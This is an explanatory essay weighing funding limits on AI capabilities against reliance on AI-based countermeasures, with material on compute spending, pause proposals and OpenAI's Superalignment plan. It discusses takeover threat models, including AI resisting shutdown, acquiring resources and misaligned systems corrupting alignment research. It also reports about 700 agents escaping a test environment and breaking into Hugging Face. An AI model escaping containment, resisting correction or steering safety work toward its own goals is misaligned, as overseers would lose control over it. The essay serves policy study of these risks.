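# Limiting investment in AI capabilities or relying on later AI-based countermeasures as the response to AGI risk

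## What is at issue, and how money becomes AI capability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do, at their level or above it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies that build the most capable systems, have declared plans to create it, and many people who study the prospect fear the outcome. Some of them want to limit the money that goes into making AI more capable. Others reply that advanced AI will bring problems that people cannot solve without its help, so that a cut in investment would also cut off the remedy. Stated exactly, the two claims are these:

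Claim one: limiting investment in AI capabilities is the only credible response to concerns about AGI.

Claim two: some problems that advanced AI creates will yield only, or will yield best, to advanced AI.

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, regardless of what it is inclined to do. Funding restraint means limiting the money spent on increasing those capabilities, either voluntarily or by law. An AI-based countermeasure relies on capable AI to address a danger from AI. One example is software that finds and repairs security holes before attackers can use them.

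The claims do not directly contradict each other. Claim one is stronger, because a single other credible response would refute it. Claim two covers only some problems and leaves open how advanced the AI must be, so someone can accept it and still think that the models of 2026 are good enough. If a limit prevented those problems from arising, claim two would still be true but would have no practical relevance. The claims conflict in practice if dangerous systems arrive despite the limit, or if the remedy needs a more capable model than the limit permits.

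Companies that build AI are themselves divided. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warned in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that its technology could pose existential risks, and it delayed the training of a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Weeks later it completed the largest stock-market debut on record. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had meanwhile called on all the laboratories at the frontier to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and US President Donald Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

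### The risks in question

Definitions of AGI differ in strictness. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) defines it as a computer system as capable as humans at any task, a stricter standard than human-level ability at nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compares it with large organisations of people rather than with the best individual.

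An AGI-specific risk is a danger that arises only from AI at or near general human ability. Fraud with cloned voices does not count, since much weaker systems already make it possible. The hacking incidents that AI agents caused earlier in 2026 are a borderline case because existing models did the damage but acted on their own. Three dangers clearly meet the definition.

The risk that receives most attention is loss of human control, which depends on alignment, meaning making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Thompson sets out the usual reasoning. Developers want a system that takes a broad goal and works out the steps, because spelling out every step would cost too much. Such a system chooses subgoals, and a few of them help with almost any goal: acquiring resources, staying in operation and improving itself. Alignment can fail because developers specify the wrong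 goal, or because training instils a different goal that happens to score well until the system goes into use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligent system whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which converts first the Earth and then more and more of the universe into paperclips. The system has no malice towards people, but they own and are made of material it can use.

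AI could be used to seize power even if it is not misaligned. Suppose a head of government loses an election and wants to stay in office. He needs soldiers, police and clerks to cooperate, and some of them will refuse. If obedient AI systems do their work, nobody is left to refuse. Misalignment is also unnecessary for misuse at a level that only such systems allow. For example, a small group with no training in virology could obtain a pathogen worse than any in nature from a system with the skill of a whole laboratory. A system that faithfully does what its user intends increases both dangers, so solving alignment would not by itself settle concerns about AGI.

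### From spending to capability

Most of the money invested in AI models is spent on compute, which means the specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. Compute is Anthropic's biggest expense, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports that single data-centre sites draw from 300 megawatts to more than a gigawatt, and the top of that range matches the output of a nuclear reactor.

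Cloud companies build most of these sites and rent them to AI developers, who book the capacity long before they use it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts Anthropic's signed contracts for chips and computing capacity at roughly $800 billion, with terms running as far as 2036. Anthropic links its recent revenue to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Money committed in late 2026 may therefore not improve a model's abilities until 2028.

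Salaries pay for the researchers who decide how to use the chips. They try most ideas on small models first, whether a new mix of training text, a change in the network's design, or a different way of rewarding good answers. These experiments raise algorithmic efficiency, which means developers need less compute to reach a given capability. Developers then use the ideas that work in a large training run, in which software adjusts the model's internal numbers using a vast body of data. A further stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for answers that pass a check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this stage has driven the recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can verify the answer, but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction.

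Deployment, the running of a finished model for its users, feeds back into the earlier stages. The developer uses customers' payments to buy more compute, and can use the model in its own research. A trained model also gives better answers to hard questions when it can use more compute on each one, so capability depends partly on money spent after training.

Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access accounted for at most $640 million and that at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, went to training, research and internal use. However, Anthropic runs all its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split. The same chips can train a more capable model, serve customers or run safety experiments,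 so a limit on capabilities investment alone would have to separate these uses within the pool.

### Where the money comes from

Four kinds of funding pay for this work, and they respond to different pressures.

Private investment in AI, meaning money from outside shareholders and lenders, rose from $5 billion worldwide in 2013 to $150 billion in 2024, according to Stanford figures cited by Thompson. A single company's fundraising can now approach that 2024 total. Anthropic (2026) offered about 956 million shares of its own at $83 each, or about $79 billion before fees, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports a private placement of another $26 billion.

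Reinvested revenue is larger still. According to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated $542.9 billion in cash from their operations in the first nine months of 2026 and spent $556.9 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets (capital expenditure). Their existing businesses thus brought in nearly enough to cover this spending, and reserves, borrowing and share sales made up the difference.

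Public research funding is small compared with these sums. Thompson notes that the US and Chinese governments are putting billions of dollars into advanced AI, while the companies spend hundreds of billions. Philanthropy once mattered more to AI capabilities than it does now. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. Few foundations could pay $9 billion for six months of compute, and donors who worry about AGI mostly fund safety research and policy work.

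A limit on one of these sources leaves the others in place. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic's compute cost 201% of its revenue, so a ban on outside investment would have forced drastic cuts. A year later, compute cost 55% of revenue. The same ban would now stop the company from expanding as fast as it plans, but customers' payments alone would cover its current compute bill almost twice over. Displacement happens when money from another source replaces withdrawn money, so that total funding falls by less than the amount withdrawn.

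The sources of funding also overlap. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so a dollar they invest can come back to them as payment for computing and help pay for the next data centre. Adding the developers' compute bills to the cloud companies' capital expenditure would therefore count much of the money twice.

The scale of AI investment is usually measured by the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. An estimate in the Turkish newspaper article *Yapay zekâ yatırımları teknoloji devlerini fiziksel varlık yarışına soktu* (Yeni Akit) puts their 2026 total at $760 billion, about 85% above the previous year, which implies roughly $411 billion for 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' own plans and gets a slightly lower total of $720–740 billion: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205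 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and reaches as much as $828 billion, not far below annual US defence spending of roughly $1 trillion.

Figures for the four companies' spending in the third quarter of 2026 are close. The investment bank Jefferies puts it at $202 billion, in a report summarised by ANI (2026). Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* gives the Financial Times' figure as $207 billion, most of it for chips and server sites, and Fitzgerald's figure is just over $210 billion. The growth rates differ more, with Fitzgerald reporting a rise of 84% on a year earlier and Jefferies 108%, almost entirely because they use different figures for 2025. Analysts' consensus for 2027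 is $1.04 trillion, but Jefferies doubts that the companies will reach it now that financing has tightened.

These totals overstate what goes into raising capabilities. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, and a large part of the new computing capacity will serve existing products. The totals measure how much hardware the industry will own, and therefore how much it could use for training.

### How fast capabilities are rising

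The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers time people on a set of tasks and then test which tasks a model can finish. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given probability, usually one half. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying the news site The Information, reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it increases tenfold in a year.

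A second figure, effective compute, measures the inputs. It is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as cheaper hardware, larger budgets and better methods compound. They call the estimate conservative and stress that each component is uncertain.

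The third figure suggests that the pace has increased. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined the company's internal work over 11 weeks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a composite of benchmarks have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. That would be an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then helps to build its own successor, though people still direct the work. The finding deserves some caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted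 in more than one way.

All three figures are better evidence about work that a computer can check than about work in general. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the charts with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks completed with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's data and METR's are compatible if models improve fastest where success is easy to verify. Claim two depends on how much of AI safety research is easy to verify, which is unclear.

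### Doubts about the premise, and the questions that follow

Some scholars reject the idea that AGI poses a special danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", a possibility that Genewein and colleagues describe as an effect no larger than that of the internet or the smartphone, at a pace to which societies can adapt. Thompson assumes a misaligned superintelligence stronger than humanity and still argues that catastrophe need not follow. In his economic model, the worst outcome requires that people cannot punish the system or flee to a rival one, and that the system gives no weight to the future. A patient system would take part of what people produce and leave them enough to go on producing. People fare worse at each step of his argument, but in his model misalignment does not necessarily lead to extinction. If the sceptics are right, limiting investment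 gives up the benefits of better AI without improving safety, whereas AI-based countermeasures would still have some use against ordinary crime and error. The sceptics' arguments matter even to people who are sure of the danger, because a limit on investment needs the consent of many who doubt it, so these arguments affect whether a limit is feasible as well as whether it is wise.

For those who accept the premise, the choice between the two claims depends on five questions. Can AI systems do useful safety research before they become dangerous themselves? If they cannot, the remedy would arrive too late, and claim two is much weaker. Can AI defences keep pace with AI attacks, or does each advance help the attacker more? How much would less money slow progress, given that better methods and AI's own contribution to research also drive it? Can a limit on investment hold across companies and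 countries that have reason to evade it? Finally, what benefits would be lost through a delay, and how much time to prepare would it provide?

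## The case for limiting investment

People who want to limit investment in AI capabilities usually argue that the danger from AI grows with its capabilities, which grow with investment. They say that nobody knows how to make a system more capable than people reliably safe, and that the first serious failure of such a system may be irreversible. A remedy that relies on still more advanced AI would, in their view, have the same problem. They conclude that governments and companies have to act before these systems exist, and can do so now by limiting the money that pays for them. Those who defend these premises have asked for several different measures, but few have asked for a limit on funding itself.

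### Calls to stop, 2022 to 2026

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) contrasts two responses to the fear that someone will build a machine that takes over the world and destroys humanity. People can try to build a less destructive machine that takes over first, or they can try to keep anyone from building such machines at all. Grace thought the AI community had dismissed slowing down as impossible or useless without thinking it through. Matuschak's notes on the piece also record the complaint that researchers who hope to create something like a god become unambitious when the task is to delay it.

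In March 2023, an open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not sign. He explained in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but far too little. He argued that the main danger begins when AI becomes smarter than people, and that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds lie.

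A second open letter, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that he signed it along with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and more than 800 other prominent people. Unlike the pause proposed in 2023, the prohibition would have no fixed end date.

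Politicians took up the demand in 2026. In February the Labour peer Lord Hunt called for an international moratorium. His *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* cites the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as precedents. In July several writers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who worked on the AI 2027 forecast, proposed spreading the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September legislators in the United Kingdom and the United States had bills to ban superintelligence. The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. In November Sanders also called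 for a national moratorium on data centres, Common Dreams reports. Of these proposals, the data centre moratorium comes closest to a limit on investment, since data centres and the chips inside them absorb most of the money.

### The premises and their support

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) attributes the danger of AI to a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts protein shapes may be highly intelligent in its field, but people can control it however good it becomes, because it does nothing else and takes no action by itself. A system that combines all three properties at the highest human level could replace people instead of assisting them. Above that level, Aguirre argues, it would have goals and abilities that people could neither understand nor predict. His account implies that danger depends on which capabilities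 improve, and that a limit on all AI spending would also stop work he considers safe.

Browne, who once helped oversee nuclear weapons, argues that a superintelligent system could improve itself, copy itself and resist a shutdown, none of which a nuclear weapon can do. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models from a few years earlier lacked the skill to do this. The break-in gives his argument some support because it shows that containment becomes harder as models improve, but it does not establish that stronger systems would try to take control away from people.

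Aguirre links investment to capability through scaling laws, which are measured patterns of models improving as developers put more computation into them. He estimated in early 2025 that the people and money devoted to advancing AI already equalled a dozen Manhattan Projects. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp quote a more specific claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, raising spending from $1 billion to $10 billion adds as much intelligence as raising it from $10 billion to $100 billion.

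The same formula implies that a one-time cut would have a limited effect. Capital expenditure is growing by about 85% a year, so halving it would return spending to its level of a little over a year earlier. If growth then resumed, capabilities would stay about a year behind where they would have been. A permanent freeze would do much more, because constant resources imply constant intelligence. However, a frozen budget would still buy more computing each year as chips get cheaper, and better methods would get more out of that computing. The premise therefore supports the claim that less money means slower progress, but it doesn't show that any feasible limit would stop progress.

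Some of the best evidence that nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe comes from people working on the problem. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to find one. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His admission that there is no plan carries more weight than the same statement from a campaigner, because it reflects badly on his employer. One reason for the lack of a plan, according to Aguirre, is that nobody can reliably tell from a model's internal numbers what it will do to reach its objectives.

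Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the default outcome of building superhuman AI is that people lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). This is a stronger claim than Hubinger's, since a field can lack a plan today and find one later. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) treats the foundations of the book's case as open. The argument for limiting investment does not depend on the stronger claim, as long as the chance of failure is high enough and the failure is permanent.

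Permanence matters because engineers normally learn from failure, as when investigators find out why a bridge collapsed and the next one is built better. If a failing AI system can prevent people from correcting it, they don't get another attempt. Tests on weaker models help less than usual, because testing a model that cannot take control provides no direct evidence of what it would do if it could. Hunt cites a December 2025 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute described a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" as a worst case, which is not a forecast. Browne recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some scientists feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead after calculating that the risk was extremely small, but nobody has a comparable calculation for superintelligence.

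Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp, writing for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, object to reasoning of this kind. They say that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people gives a result that outweighs every present concern, including human rights. They also point out that the probabilities are personal judgements about something unprecedented, with no observed frequencies to support them. The first objection does not apply to the ordinary argument for restraint, because a 10% risk to the eight billion people now alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths, even without counting future people. The second objection is stronger, because a reader who rejects Hubinger's 10% has no agreed way to find a better number.

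One plan for relying on advanced AI is to align a superintelligent system and then have it solve humanity's other problems. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Müller and Spielkamp, call this plan "tempting". Advocates of restraint object that it assumes success at alignment, which nobody knows how to achieve. If developers ask a misaligned superhuman system how to align superhuman systems, its answer may serve its own goals, and the developers may be unable to tell because the problem is beyond them. The Scientific American essay *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* concludes that frontier development should pause worldwide. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom the essay discusses, agrees that alignment can have only probabilistic solutions, but thinks these may still be better than nothing.

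This is the weakest step in the argument because it applies only to remedies that need a system beyond human understanding, and some remedies may not need one. People can often check a solution they could not have found, and a weaker model that they understand may speed up safety research. Aguirre expects well-designed AI tools to help people govern more powerful AI. He rejects countermeasures that rely on superintelligence but accepts some that rely on less capable AI, so his position is compatible with a version of the opposing claim.

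In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now rather than wait for another warning shot. If a failure could be irreversible, a government that waits for proof of danger may get it too late to act. However, nobody yet knows exactly which systems would be dangerous, so a broad limit imposed early will also restrict harmless ones.

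### Why money is an attractive thing to limit

Developers commit money long before it produces capabilities. Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Only $69.8 billion of that is due within 12 months, so a limit imposed in time could in principle keep much of the computing paid for later from going into more capable models.

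Investment in AI capabilities also involves few parties. A handful of cloud companies build most of the data centres, and six companies (AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) funded Anthropic's $26 billion private placement. Sums this large are hard to hide, and publicly traded companies have to publish accounts.

A regulator can also enforce a spending limit without judging what goes on inside a model. A regulator who wants to stop a particular model must show that it is dangerous, which is hard when even its developers cannot explain its behaviour. Enforcing a spending limit requires knowing only how much a company spends and on what, although it is harder to tell what the money was spent on when the company runs all its computing as one pool.

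The main political obstacle to limiting investment is that many governments want it. Hunt complains that states are competing desperately to attract investment from AI companies while experts warn them about what it will produce. A government that limited investment would give up jobs and tax revenue that its neighbours might gain.

### Two meanings of "credible"

The claim that restraint is the only credible response can mean either that nothing else would work or that nothing else would show that the person giving the warning believes it. These claims are independent. A company could warn of extinction purely to attract attention and still be right about the danger, and a sincere warning could be mistaken.

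The demand for sincerity has some logic, because observers learn more from a sacrifice that only someone who believed the warning would make than from words alone. Jacob Coxon, 27, made such a sacrifice after three years working on pretraining, the stage in which models learn from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, he resigned, left the industry and wrote on the social network X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

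In the text reproduced in Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. He considered this a gamble that no private company should take on its own authority, and he thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

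Ten weeks later, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the sale raised about $79 billion for the company and that the shares opened 34% above the offer price. In a message that day, Amodei named loss of control over AI among the risks. He promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and not to bend to business or political pressure. People who judge a company's sincerity by its restraint would say Anthropic failed that test by raising so much money while warning of catastrophe.

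The developers reply that if they abstained, people who care less about safety would build the most advanced AI. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*.

This reply depends on quantities that nobody has measured, but a hypothetical example shows how they interact. Suppose that superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if a careless developer built it first, and a 15% chance if a careful one did. If joining the race makes the careful developer 30 percentage points more likely to be first, at the careless developer's expense, it reduces the overall risk by 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 percentage points. But joining also intensifies the race and leaves everyone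 less time for safety work. If that adds two points to the risk from each developer, the net effect is to raise the overall risk by half a point. The reply therefore holds only if the careful developer is much safer than its rival, has a real chance of winning and does little to speed up the race.

Hubinger's admission weakens the claim of a large safety gap between developers, because a company without a plan for aligning superintelligence may not be much safer than its rivals. The claim is stronger for less capable systems, where a careful developer can already take precautions that a careless one neglects. Grace (2023) argues in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* that AI development differs from an ordinary arms race, which one side can win, because the eventual winner may be the AI itself.

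What people do is therefore poor evidence of what they believe about the danger. Coxon and Hubinger hold similar views of it, but one left and the other stayed because they disagree about what continuing to build achieves. A fairer test is whether a developer supports limits that would also bind its rivals, since fear of less careful builders is no reason to oppose such limits. Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told the World Economic Forum in January that he would favour a pause if other companies and countries joined it. By contrast, when Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, warned in November that people could lose control of superintelligence, the statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that the government should intervene.

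Anthropic's finances also affect how long it could keep its promise of restraint. Public shareholders cannot force it to break the promise, since the co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. With the proceeds of the listing and the private placement, it could cover the next 12 months' commitments more than three times over, so it could afford a pause of some months. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because total commitments are about 13 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, and the company can meet them only if revenue keeps growing quickly. Business pressure could therefore come from suppliers rather than shareholders.

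Some critics suspect that warnings of existential danger attract money. Fortune notes that sceptics see such warnings as a way to make AI products seem all-powerful. Müller and Spielkamp argue that the prospect of superintelligence is convenient for the companies because it threatens no current business model. Profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Meanwhile, companies can point to safety research as evidence of responsibility while avoiding accountability for the harm their products already do. Müller and Spielkamp add that people who hold these long-term views receive "outsized resources", citing $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research.

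That money shows that warnings attract donations for safety research, but not that investors buy shares because of the warnings rather than revenue, as the suspicion requires. The sum is also less than half of one per cent of what Anthropic raised in its listing, and it did not pay for capabilities. Coxon denied that the fears were a "marketing stunt" and said that many executives soften their language in public and express more fear in private. This is one person's testimony, though he no longer has a stake in the industry's reputation. The critics' concern about present harms does not depend on whether the suspicion is correct, and they could support limiting investment because of those harms even if they reject the argument about AGI.

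### What the word "only" requires

If the premises are true, they rule out building superintelligence with today's safety methods and hoping for the best. They also rule out letting a single careful company race ahead on its own judgement, and any plan to build a superhuman system first and rely on it to make itself safe.

It is harder to judge whether slowing down would help. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, claims that slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat and that only a worldwide prohibition can prevent it. Kokotajlo in effect disagrees, arguing that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. Miotti is right if nobody can solve alignment in the time gained, because the outcome would then be the same. But the premise is only that nobody knows how to solve it yet. Someone who signs a statement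 calling for prohibition until scientists agree on safety accepts that research might one day succeed, and so also has reason to value more time.

The premises support the conclusion that nobody should build superintelligence under present conditions, and a funding limit is one of several ways to prevent this. Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and stricter safety requirements for more dangerous systems. He would also encourage controllable tools for medicine and science. These measures are compatible with every premise, and none of them limits investment, although each would make some investments less attractive.

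Advocates of restraint mostly prefer measures other than limiting investment. Yudkowsky and Soares propose delaying superintelligence everywhere until alignment is guaranteed, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site that discusses their book. Miotti wants to ban superintelligence but let other AI development continue, because he considers AI in general vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. Aguirre asks for hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so he thinks governments could enforce a cap through the supply chain.

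There are practical reasons to prefer a cap on compute to a limit on funding. A funding limit would restrict drug discovery as well as work towards superintelligence, because the same money can pay for either. Some of the investment may also move to places the limit doesn't cover, and a limit that was safe when it was set would become unsafe as better methods let developers do more with the same money. Compute is more closely tied to the danger than funding is, though better methods would weaken a compute cap too.

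A ban on superintelligence targets the danger directly, but it is harder to apply than a limit on investment. Someone has to decide whether a planned system would be superintelligent before it exists, and if the thresholds are unknown, as Yudkowsky argues, developers could cross one by accident. Funding and computation are much easier to measure than intelligence. This is the main attraction of limiting investment, and it may be why Sanders combines a ban with a moratorium on data centres.

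The conditions for lifting a ban may also be hard to meet. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. He infers that a ban would lead governments to set up an approved institution to build it, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Governments already control armies and police, and Ball regards a consortium of them with sole control of the technology as the worst possible builder. A ban need not lead there, since scientists might reach agreement on safety through theory and experiments on weaker systems. But that possibility is in tension with the argument for restraint that weaker systems reveal too little about stronger ones. If they do reveal too little, the conditions set in October 2025 may never be met, which would make the ban permanent. A limit on investment therefore has to leave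 room for work on systems below the danger line if that work can reveal enough to establish safety.

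## The case for relying on advanced AI to solve the problems it creates

AI systems that are not yet dangerous could do some of the work of making stronger ones safe, as well as provide evidence of whether those systems would be safe. Supporters of this approach argue that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of difficult research, and that the people who can do it are few and slow to train. A developer can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow and replace them all when a better model arrives, so the supply of help grows along with the danger. If AI speeds up work on capabilities while people alone do the safety work, safety falls further behind. Supporters add that someone will build advanced systems whatever cautious developers do, and that researchers can study some faults only in the systems that show them.

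Several proposals are based on this reasoning, and they require different amounts of trust in AI. Researchers could delegate alignment research to AI systems. Governments and companies could use AI to foresee dangers and negotiate agreements. Many AI systems could monitor one another, or a system built to have no goals of its own could guard against systems that have goals.

### Automated alignment research, 2022 to 2024

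In March 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed what he called a minimal viable product for alignment on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He meant an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. He thought people might not be able to find a complete solution by themselves. The system would not need to be smarter than the best human experts or have access to the open internet. It also would not need to reveal everything it knew, as long as some of what it produced was useful.

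The mechanism relies on ideas being easier to judge than to invent, so that people could ask a model for a hundred ideas, or a million, and keep the best. Leike also argued that if people cannot recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI help, they will also fail to adopt good proposals from human colleagues, and research without AI would be stuck as well.

He acknowledged one serious drawback. A system that is good at alignment research is probably close to one that is good at AI research in general, and might speed up capabilities more than safety. But he expected AI research to be automated anyway, so he thought building the alignment version would not change the overall pace. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* calls this answer confusing and predicts that product incentives will push companies to use powerful research tools to speed up everything. A commenter on the Alignment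 Forum's page for *A minimal viable product for alignment* thought that getting good research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing the research directly, and that the two go together because working hard on alignment is a good way to learn how to automate it.

OpenAI adopted the plan on 5 July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the date of the announcement. Existing training methods depend on people judging a model's answers, so they stop working once people can't evaluate those answers. The team therefore aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and run it on vast amounts of compute. It planned to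 use AI to help people judge difficult work, to search the resulting model for hidden faults, and to deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its tests caught them. AXRP's *24 – Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, describes the intended researcher as "trustworthy". Achieving this is the hard part, because an untrustworthy researcher could corrupt all the work built on its results.

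OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left. It had lasted less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised compute. Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of compute would have shrunk as the company's total grew. If that total doubled every year, the amount promised in 2023 would make up little more than 1% of it by July 2027, when the four years end. Leike moved to Anthropic, which, according to Hubinger, still has no plan for aligning superintelligence.

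This history is mainly evidence about whether a company will give automated alignment research the computing power it needs. The plan requires a developer to take chips away from products and new models when those are most profitable. One of the richest developers publicly promised to do so and, by these accounts, did not. The history is only weak evidence about whether such research can work, because nobody ran the programme at the scale its founders asked for.

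### How much copies can add

A hypothetical example shows how much a large number of AI copies could speed up alignment research. Suppose 300 people work on alignment, and each result takes ten months of one person's time, with eight months spent on ideas, code and experiments and two on judging whether the result is right. Together they finish 30 results a month. Now add 30,000 copies of an AI system, each doing a tenth as much work in a month as a person, which is equivalent to adding 3,000 researchers. If the copies can do every step, output rises elevenfold, to 330 results a month.

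Suppose instead that the developer trusts only people to judge results. If all 300 people do this, they can judge 150 results a month, which caps output at five times the original level. Producing those results takes 12,000 copies, so the other 18,000 add nothing, and adding more would not help. Halving the time it takes to judge a result would double the cap, so better ways of checking would help far more than additional copies. Chips can impose a similar cap, because an alignment experiment on a large model uses the same hardware as the copies that designed it.

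Lower quality can also mean that more of the work is wrong. If half of the people's 30 results hold up, they produce 15 sound results a month. If only one in ten of the copies' results holds up, the 150 that are judged also include 15 sound ones, so 30,000 copies yield no more sound results than the people do. More errors would also get through. If the judges accept every sound result and a tenth of the unsound ones, they would accept 1.5 unsound results a month from the people and 13.5 from the copies, nearly half of all the copies' work they accept. And if a problem needs an idea that the model cannot form, every copy will miss it.

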